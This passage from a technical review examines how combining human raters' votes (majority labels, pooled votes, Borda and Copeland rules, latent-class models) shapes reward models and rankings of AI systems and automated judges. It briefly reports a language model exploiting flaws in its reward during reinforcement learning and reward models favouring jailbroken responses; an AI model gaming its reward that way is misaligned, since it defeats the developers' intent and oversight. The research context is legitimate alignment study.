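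Developers who have only one vote per pair can't use vote shares as labels. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each pair. They converted these into a margin m, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for an 8–2 vote and 0 for an even split, and changed the training loss to −log σ(gap − m). This widens the reward gap on pairs where the simulated voters agree, whereas a soft label narrows it on contested pairs.

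Their test had 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how ten others would vote. On the 106 prompts with more than one right answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 prompts with a single right answer, it hardly changed (0.802 and 0.799). A correlation from 106 pairs has a standard error of about 0.07, so the improvement may be due to chance.

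### Training on agreed or contested pairs

Some developers avoid the problem by removing contested pairs, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer2. An early experiment by Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests that this has a drawback. They took comparisons from OpenAI's summarization data that several people had judged, and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering the full range and one chosen at random.

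The reward model trained on comparisons with the full range of rater agreement was the most accurate on 1,267 new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons was the least accurate. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' scores and expert ratings of other summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
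| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Their explanation is that raters agree on a pair of summaries when one is obviously worse, for example because it is ungrammatical, so a model trained only on those pairs learns superficial signs of quality. A model can learn finer distinctions from contested pairs, but their labels are unreliable, so a model trained only on them learns little.

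The low-agreement result is convincing because that model did worst in every column. The differences between the other three are harder to interpret. Gooding and Mansoor say the random set was similar in makeup to the full-range set, yet the two models' correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. If similar training sets can produce such different results, the advantage of a full range over high agreement could also be partly due to chance.

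### Effects on the language model

Fang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the final language model. They trained several reward models on MultiPref and tested each in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model generated up to 64 responses and the reward model picked one. In the other test, they trained a small Llama model against the reward model with proximal policy optimization. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the results of both tests.

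Reward models trained on majority labels and those trained on soft labels performed similarly in best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the scores of the majority-label version soon fell as the language model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The soft-label version did not show the same rapid decline.

Inflated reward gaps would produce this pattern. Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, so stretching every gap wouldn't change the selection. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. The team kept the penalty coefficient at 0.02 throughout, so larger gaps would leave the language model less restrained. The mean-and-variance model without anchors also declined quickly, even though it had learned from soft labels, perhaps because nothing fixes the scale of its rewards. If scale is the cause, a higher penalty would repair much of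 the damage, but the experiment didn't vary the penalty.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared how much five ways of handling rater disagreement reduced a language model's toxicity score.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
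| Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

The first and last rows probably involve different amounts of training data, since keeping all ratings gives several examples per item and requiring unanimity discards most contested items. The middle three are easier to compare because each leaves one value per item. Averaging clearly beat the majority vote, which barely beat a single random rating. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a better match to people's preferences, though, and a model can achieve it by refusing more often.

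Other studies varied the training pairs or the type of reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained a small summarizer against each of their reward models and measured word overlap with reference summaries. The full-range reward model gave the best results before overfitting set in, and the low-agreement one gave the worst. Wang, He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model against two reward models. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with their diffusion reward model and 71.5 with ArmoRM. Both reward models had learned from combined scores, so the difference can't come from keeping individual votes.

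### Dawid–Skene and item-response labels

A literature search found no experiment that trains a separate reward model on the output of a Dawid–Skene or item-response model, though one may exist. The closest work is by Huang and colleagues, who used Dawid–Skene labels to tune a language model by direct preference optimization, with no separate reward model. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine noisy labels marking situations that a reinforcement learning agent had not learned to handle safely, but the aim was to find those situations rather than to learn a reward.

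Training on Dawid–Skene probabilities would probably leave much of the overconfidence in place, because they can be much closer to the majority label than to the vote share. An item-response model should do better, because it estimates the reward gap itself.

Developers may not need to combine the votes before training. *Deep learning from crowds* (2017) describes doing so as inferior to learning about the raters and the task together, and adds a neural network layer that represents each rater separately. Similarly, a reward model could learn each rater's sensitivity during training, but Shejole and colleagues have left this to future work.

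## Should a reward model follow the majority winner or the average vote?

If raters disagree because they want different things, better error estimates won't resolve the disagreement. A developer who trains one reward model on all their votes has to decide how much each preference counts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every training objective for preference data contains such a decision, because it combines many people's votes into one ranking. Majority labels and pooled votes correspond to two well-known voting rules, which can pick different winners.

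### One population, two winners

Suppose that 55% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C. The other 45% rank B first, C second and A last. Three standard definitions describe the result:

- The Borda count of a response is the sum of its vote shares against each of the other responses.
- The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses it beats by a majority.
- A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority.

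| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 1 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | 0 |

A is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Copeland score, although 45% of people rank it last. B has the highest Borda count because everyone ranks it first or second.

Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and in that case both rules pick the response with more than half the votes. The choice of rule still matters because one network scores the responses to every prompt. If A, B and C are three styles of answer, comparisons from many prompts together determine how the network ranks the styles.

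### Why pooled votes favor the Borda winner

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's votes ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score.

At the best fit, each response's predicted vote shares add up to the same total as its actual shares. That total is 1.45 for B against A and C, and 1.10 for A against B and C. If one response has a higher reward than another, the model predicts that it wins more than half the votes against the other and a larger share against any third response. The response with the larger total, B, must therefore have the higher reward.

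In the example, the best-fitting rewards are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. No three scores can reproduce all the vote shares, so training spreads the error across the pairs. Keeping every vote avoids the inflation that majority labels cause, but it doesn't guarantee accurate reward gaps when people's rankings conflict like this.

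Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the rater's identity as one kind of hidden context, which is anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model. Another kind is the instruction a rater received. In an Anthropic dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The team trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on pairs with one safe response and one response to a successful jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the jailbroken response 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. The last figure fell to 13.4% when the team used a model that predicts a spread of scores and ranked responses by the low end of that spread.

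*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* illustrates hidden context among raters with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives the others of information they badly need.

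The Borda count misses this because it depends on where a response falls in each person's ranking, not on how much they stand to gain or lose. It gives the same ranking as average utility if every step down a person's ranking lowers that person's utility by the same amount. The two also agree if people differ from the average only by random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

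### Borda depends on the alternatives

The Borda winner can also change with the responses that raters see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that this remains true with unlimited data, and that direct preference optimization has the same problem. In the example above, everyone agrees that C is worse than B, but how often C is sampled still affects whether A or B wins. If developers sample A and B equally often, A ranks first when C makes up less than 10% of the sampled responses, and B ranks first when C makes up more.

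Shirali and colleagues used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the winner.

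Raters can also gain by voting insincerely. If A's supporters vote for C over B, although they prefer B, B's Borda count falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00. A then wins with 1.10. Under majority rule they have no reason to do this, because A already wins, and B's supporters are too few to stop it. (Other populations do give people a reason to misreport under majority rule.)

### The case for majority labels

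Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, make the strongest principled argument for majority labels. Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Four of them matter here:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- **Majority consistency:** if more than half of people rank a response first, the rule ranks it first.
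- **Condorcet consistency:** if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule ranks it first.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies only Pareto optimality. It fails the other three criteria in the example because more than half of people rank A first and the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C.

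Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the votes on each pair with the majority label makes the reward model follow the Copeland rule, which satisfies all four. They call this method Copeland RLHF. The argument about totals is the same as before, except that a response now gets 1 for each majority win instead of its vote share.

They also use the result to explain why ordinary RLHF works well despite failing these axioms. Developers often collect only one label per comparison, so every recorded vote share is 0 or 1, and that single vote is also the majority vote. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model will rank it first.

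### A ranking without reward gaps

The proof assumes that training reaches a best fit at finite rewards, which is impossible when there is a Condorcet winner. With majority labels, A's wins against B and C total 2, and a best fit would need A's predicted win shares to add up to the same total. Each share is below 1 at any finite reward gap, so their sum is always below 2 and the likelihood has no maximum at finite rewards.

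Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small penalty on the squared size of the rewards. This gives a finite solution and preserves the Copeland ranking, so the conclusion about winners still holds. But the penalty now determines the reward gaps. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, and the loss is summed over the three pairs, the gap between A and B is 1.8 when λ is 0.1 and 3.4 when λ is 0.01.

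The reward gap between B and C equals the gap between A and B in both cases, although everyone prefers B to C and only 55% prefer A to B. Reinforcement learning uses the size of these gaps, so Copeland RLHF justifies the order of the responses but not how strongly the language model should favor one over another.

### Whose majority?

The axioms are about the majority in the votes a developer has collected. A panel of three often disagrees with the majority of the population when opinion is closely divided. If a different random panel judges each pair in the example, every panel prefers B to C, but panels can vote for or against A.

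| Raters per pair | A beats both others | B beats both others | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| 5 | 35% | 41% | 24% |
| 19 | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| 101 | 71% | 16% | 13% |

In a Condorcet cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with every label. With panels of three raters, the population's Condorcet winner ranks first only a third of the time, and B ranks first more often.

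Learning from many similar prompts doesn't fix this. A panel of three prefers A to B 57% of the time, and A to C just as often. Averaged over many panels, A wins 1.15 comparisons and B wins 1.43, so a reward model that fits these averages still ranks B first. A overtakes B only if panels have at least 19 raters. So when opinion is split 55–45, majority labels from the usual three to five raters are closer to the Borda count than to the Copeland rule.

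The explanation of why ordinary RLHF works has the same weakness. With one label per pair, the reward model follows the winner of the recorded labels, but each label is one random person's vote. Averaging those votes over many similar prompts produces the Borda ranking again. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs far more labelers and data than developers now collect.

### Sharing the answers out

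A language model can give different people different answers. Xiao and colleagues propose that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the model should produce it 60% of the time. They call this preference matching, and prove that ordinary training on pooled votes achieves it at the reward-modeling step whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits the vote shares. Training on majority labels can't achieve it, because the labels don't record the shares. The majority-label method that Xiao and colleagues recommend therefore does worse on this criterion than the pooled-vote training it replaces.

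Xiao and colleagues' most demanding criterion, group preference matching, covers populations that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. The population is divided into groups that such models do fit, and the target is the average of the right mix of responses for each group, weighted by group size. In the example, the language model would give answer A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that ordinary reward modeling fails this criterion. Copeland RLHF also fails it, because it favors A far more strongly than 55% to 45%.

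The criterion also needs a rule for forming the groups. Two people might rank three responses in exactly opposite orders. If they form one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each response should appear a third of the time. If each person is a separate group, each person's favorite should appear half the time and the middle response should never appear. This case contradicts a theorem stated by Xiao and colleagues that the target doesn't depend on the grouping.

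### Axioms for a limited reward model

The reward model discussed so far could give each response any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a linear reward model, which computes a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that training it on pooled votes can violate pairwise majority consistency. It can also violate Pareto optimality, which means the model can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the other.

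Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how training can give the wrong sign to a small difference that everyone agrees about. When groups disagree, large weights raise the loss because they produce confident predictions that many votes contradict. Training therefore limits the total weight and puts most of it on differences that are large or common in the data.

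Ge and colleagues prove that majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency when a linear model can represent the majority's ranking. But no linear rule that uses only majority outcomes can guarantee Pareto optimality. If the model can't satisfy every majority label, it has to violate some of them, and without the vote counts there is no way to tell which ones were unanimous.

This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose reward model has no such limits. Real reward models fall in between. Hollender and Kraiczy find that Pareto failures remain possible with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often the failures occur in practice. For linear rewards, they also show that, under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality returns if comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the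 differences are equally large. Majority consistency can still fail. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, more flexible features create another problem, because a model that distinguishes more responses also encounters more cycles that no single score can fit.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear model can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. Like Copeland RLHF, it ranks responses without measuring how much better one is than another.

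Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead let each response's score deviate from the linear formula, but the deviations can't carry over to new responses, so only the linear part is usable. On a real dataset with individual raters' votes, it violated the axioms 16% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

### The sign estimator

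Majority labels need several votes per pair. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to learn the population's majority preference from only one vote per pair. Their loss function gives the reward model a penalty of one for each vote it predicts wrongly and zero for each it predicts correctly, regardless of the reward gap. If 55% of people prefer A to B, ranking A higher gives fewer wrong predictions than ranking B higher.

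Their real target is average utility, and they assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, in which case the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Even then, the standard loss can get the ranking wrong because it gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Someone who already picks A 95% of the time can hardly vote for it more often, however much they care.

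In general, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the responses. For a linear reward, it also recovers the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, which majority labels don't guarantee, but not the overall scale. Its error bound shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many votes. The loss is also hard to minimize exactly, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

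They tested the method on 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated each simulated person's preferences on 43,834 pairs. The team fitted a linear utility to each person and treated the average of these utilities as the truth.

| Measure | Standard loss | Sign estimator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average | 63° | 42° | 34% |
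| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% | 29% |

The paper's text reports that misranked pairs fell from roughly 13% to under 8%, a 40% reduction, but the figures in its table work out to a 29% reduction. The reduction grew to 38% when the team exaggerated the differences between people.

Aouad and colleagues also tried the mixture algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF*. It did better with two groups than a single pooled model did, but worse with three or five groups than with two. The sign estimator outperformed all of them. Each simulated rater supplied only five votes, so mixtures might do better with more votes per person. The experiment didn't include majority labels from panels.

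Symmetry is a strong assumption. Aouad and colleagues motivate their method with a population in which 70% of people mildly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the mild preference is a gap of 1 and the strong one a gap of 10, the average gap is 2.3 in favor of the minority's choice, but the majority's choice still gets 51% of the votes. The standard loss therefore picks the wrong response. The sign estimator does too, because this population isn't symmetric. Aouad and colleagues did find that the estimator helped in their simulation, which didn't impose symmetry.

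### Which target suits which task?

The majority winner is a reasonable target when a developer must choose one answer for everyone, people have roughly equal stakes, and the panels are large enough to identify the majority. A Condorcet winner also still wins if a clearly worse response is added. The majority winner is a poor choice when 45% of people would get the answer they like least and a widely acceptable alternative exists.

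The Borda count favors compromises, which makes pooled votes a sensible default for everyday questions of style. But a compromise can disappoint most people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups, in which one strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium has the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward. Majority rule also picks medium, which beats each alternative with 50.3% of the vote.

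Average utility is the better target when a minority has much more at stake, as with the Pell Grants. Shirali and colleagues argue that a weighted average is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the votes. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group doesn't, because comparisons can't be used to determine each group's zero point. But average utility gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which can't be determined from their choices alone.

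Anonymous votes are not enough to learn average utility without an assumption such as symmetry. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons from the same person allow an approximate correction, because the pair gives some information about how much preferences vary between people. A developer who may later want to learn average utility should therefore record who cast each vote, which a file of majority labels leaves out.

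## Which evaluation claims depend on how the votes were combined?

Developers also use human votes to test AI systems. They rank systems by how often raters prefer their responses, and they check automated judges and reward models against human labels. How they combine the votes can change the results even when the tested systems stay the same.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose three raters compare systems X and Y on five prompts. X wins three prompts by 2–1 and loses the other two by 0–3. X wins 60% of the majority labels but only 40% of the individual votes.

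More data doesn't always remove the conflict between vote shares and majority labels. If 70% of people prefer X on 70% of prompts, and nobody prefers it on the rest, X gets 49% of the votes but wins 55% of the majority labels from panels of three and 59% of those from panels of five.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, prove that majority labels can reverse the order of two classifiers. They recommend scoring a system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, which gives an unbiased estimate of how well the system satisfies a randomly chosen person. Satisfying a randomly chosen person is the right goal when raters disagree because they want different things. When each item has a correct answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, they find no panel size that always gives the right order, and a panel of three can get the order wrong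 where a single rater gets it right.

### When experts and crowdworkers pick different winners

A ranking can also depend on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares experts with crowdworkers in MultiPref, where two raters from each group judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so about half the expert "majorities" depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two raters in each group agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On another 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

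Chance alone could produce reversals at about this rate, so they don't show that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose that on every pair of responses, 82% of experts and 82% of crowdworkers prefer the same one. Two experts who agree with each other and two crowdworkers who agree with each other would then choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. A comparison between two groups of crowdworkers would show how much of the 9.2% reversal rate is due to chance, but the study doesn't include one.

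MultiPref contains responses from six AI models. Jha ranked the models once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and the two rankings were identical. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate, so if experts change the winner from X to Y in ten comparisons and from Y to X in ten others, neither model's position changes. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the dataset's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items, and the ranking of its six models also stayed the same.

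The tie-breaking rule had a larger effect than the choice of raters. The table compares expert and crowd labels under different rules. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

| Rule for two raters who disagree | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau | Models displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the pair | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
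| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and 2.5% in the first two rows refer to the same pairs, about 265 of them, as a share of the 2,885 and of all 10,461. The last rule changes the ranking because response B wins 1.78 times as often as response A in this dataset, and the rule turns many of B's wins into ties or losses. This shows that an apparently minor convention can change the rank of most models, although nobody would choose this rule for a real leaderboard.

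### Would a larger leaderboard change?

Jha warns that six models are too few to show that rankings are robust. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models whose win rates are less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks.

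Jha estimates that switching raters would displace at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86. Jha assumes that the models are evenly spaced over the same 20-point range as the original six, which puts neighbors 2.2 points apart, and that changes in win rate are independent and normally distributed. Each neighboring pair then swaps with probability 0.195, and the chance of at least one swap among nine pairs is 1 − 0.805⁹, or 0.86. For 20 models, the same calculation gives 0.9997.

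Jha supports the method by noting that it gives 28.1% for six models, while resampling the real comparisons gives 28.2%. This agreement looks like a coincidence, because the 28.1% assumes six evenly spaced models and the real gaps range from 0.8 to 11.1 points. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about 60%. The resampling also kept the same raters, so it measured how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, not how much it would change with a new group of raters.

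The figure of 0.86 is therefore a rough guess. The general point is sound, because a small change can reverse the order of many pairs of models on a crowded leaderboard. But most of those swaps would involve models with nearly equal win rates, so a developer would lose little by picking either.

### Correcting a ranking for rater differences

*STABLEVAL* ranks AI systems using a latent-class model of how raters confuse one label with another. The five-prompt example shows how such a model can change a ranking. If all raters are independent and 80% accurate, X's response has a 0.80 probability of being better after a 2–1 win and a 0.015 probability after a 0–3 loss. With three such wins and two such losses, X's expected score is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.015)/5, or 49%.

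| Method | X's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 60% | X |
| Latent-class probabilities | 49% | Y |
| Vote share | 40% | Y |

An item-response model that gives each system one score and assumes all raters are equally sensitive would match the vote share, since its best-fitting probability that a rater prefers X is 40%.

The latent-class score is also more stable than the majority score. If one of the two raters who chose X drops out of a 2–1 vote, X's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the dissenter drops out instead, it rises to 0.94. A majority label would go from a full win to a tie in the first case and stay the same in the second. But if raters have different tastes, 49% is not an estimate of the share of people who prefer X.

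Rasch models correct for differences in how severely raters judge. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hatefulness. People had already rated the comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. All nine models were more willing than the median human rater to mark comments as hateful.

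A difference in severity changes how many comments pass a cutoff, but not their order. So a scale based only on the language models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

The ranking can change if a rater's severity depends on the content. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine models were more willing than expected to flag comments about Muslims, and 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group showed a statistically significant difference. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less willing to give higher ratings. A ranking of chatbots by harmfulness could therefore change if one chatbot's responses mentioned certain groups more often. However, Sachdeva and Boudol studied comments written by people and did not rank chatbots. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected a ranking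 of language models for rater severity, but their result is open to doubt.

High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that a scale works. The nine models agreed closely about whether comments called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. But a higher answer among the five possible ones did not consistently indicate a more violent comment.

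### Does an automated judge agree with people?

Many developers replace human raters with a judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses. They usually test the judge by measuring how often its answer matches a single label that combines several people's votes.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this test can favor the wrong judge when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose people rate 100 comments for toxicity. They consider 60 harmless, 20 toxic, and 20 reasonable to label either way. When they have to choose, they call those last 20 harmless.

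- Judge 1 accepts exactly the same answers as people do for all 100 comments, but calls the 20 unclear ones toxic when it has to choose. It matches 80% of the human labels.
- Judge 2 accepts only "harmless" for the 20 unclear comments and gets ten of the clear ones wrong. It matches 90% of the human labels.

A moderator may want to remove every comment that could reasonably count as toxic. If the judges can give more than one answer, Judge 1 leads to the right decision on all 100 comments, while Judge 2, which does better on the usual test, does so on only 70.

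Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as judging toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges that did best on forced choices performed up to 31% worse in later use than judges chosen by comparing all the answers that people and judges found reasonable. In an earlier version with eight judges, the best judge of toxicity, Mistral Small, ranked seventh on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

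These human standards were partly simulated because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. The team had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and they tried a range of values based on how the language models behaved. The results show that the ranking of judges can depend heavily on this unknown rate, but they don't show that Mistral Small is the best judge of toxicity.

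The experiments also support keeping every vote when only forced choices are available. Comparing the spread of a judge's answers with the spread of human votes generally selected better judges than comparing single labels. It did nearly as well as the full method until about 20% to 30% of people who rejected a label when forced to choose would also have accepted it. For new data, the team recommends adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Developers with an existing dataset can instead collect both kinds of answer for a small sample, and 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

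### A fair human baseline for judges

Developers often compare how often a judge agrees with the majority label to how often two people agree with each other. This unfairly favors the judge, because the majority label contains fewer errors than a single person's vote. If every rater and the judge are 80% accurate and make independent errors, two raters agree 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority of three raters 74% of the time. A fair baseline would compare each person with the combined vote of the others.

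*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline to recheck three earlier studies of judges in software engineering. People and judges had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The combined label was the median rating. The table shows some of the results, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Task | Judge vs. median | Person vs. person | Person vs. median of the others |
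|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why code changed, all items | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Explaining why code changed, contested items | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all items | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In each row, the judge agrees with the median more than people agree with each other. With the fair baseline, people do better in the first and third rows, and the judge's lead in the second is no longer statistically significant. Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the fair baseline on every criterion, though not always significantly.

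A second problem arises when researchers look only at contested items. Selecting items because the raters disagreed guarantees that the raters' agreement will be low. The judge's ratings played no part in the selection, so its agreement isn't lowered in the same way. On the code summaries with the most disagreement, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by 0.43. But when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the contested summaries, that person seemed to beat the others by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller than the person's.

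Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently agree with people more than the older judges did. The team reused the original studies' prompts, so newer models might do better with prompts written for them. All the tasks used rating scales, so the size of the effect could differ for comparisons, though the statistical problem would be the same.

### Which people does the judge agree with?

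Jha tested three openly available judges on MultiPref, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. The differences were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points on pairs where the judge chose the same response in either order. On the measure Jha had chosen in advance, which includes all pairs, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of them could be due to chance.

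A judge would also agree less with experts if the expert labels were noisier. Jha rejected this explanation because the effect was smaller for judges that gave more consistent answers, whereas label noise should make it larger for those judges. That pattern is weak evidence because it comes from only three judges, each tested on a different subset of pairs.

The order of the responses mattered more than the choice of raters. Swapping the two responses reversed the judges' preferences on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. In another test, changing only the required answer format left just 47.2% of a judge's answers the same. Researchers who claim that a judge agrees with people therefore need to state who the people were, how their votes were combined, and how the judge was prompted.

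### Judges on pairs that divide raters

A judge can match the majority vote well and still give no sign that raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues used the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark to measure how often a judge chose a winner instead of calling a tie.

| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
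| Diverging, significant both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge chose a winner about as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it chose a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs, but not for the most divided ones. If these are the same held-out pairs as in the reward-model tests, the standard errors for diverging pairs are about 3 points on MultiPref and more than 4 on HelpSteer2, and those for the most divided pairs are 5 or 6 points on both datasets. The drop on HelpSteer2 may therefore be due to chance.

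Choosing a winner can be reasonable when the vote is 3–1, but it becomes a problem when a benchmark repeatedly rewards one side of a real disagreement. On diverging pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time. For unclear prompts, a judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user what they meant. A model that asks for clarification would therefore score lower, even if many users prefer that behavior.

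The team then looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by a judge. They used their five-way classifier to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters, and read them. In 21 cases, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six cases, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. Scores would then depend less on taste, but the benchmark would not measure how a model handles requests on which people disagree.

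### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict individual votes. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a model that ranks A higher matches a randomly chosen vote 70% of the time, and no model can do better without information about the voter.

Suppose a test set has three kinds of pairs. On half of them, 90% of people prefer the same response. On a quarter, 70% do, and on the remaining quarter, 55% do. A perfect reward model, which always ranks the more popular response higher, would get the following scores.

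| Reference label | Accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| One random vote | 76% |
| Majority of three | 83% |
| Majority of five | 85% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% |

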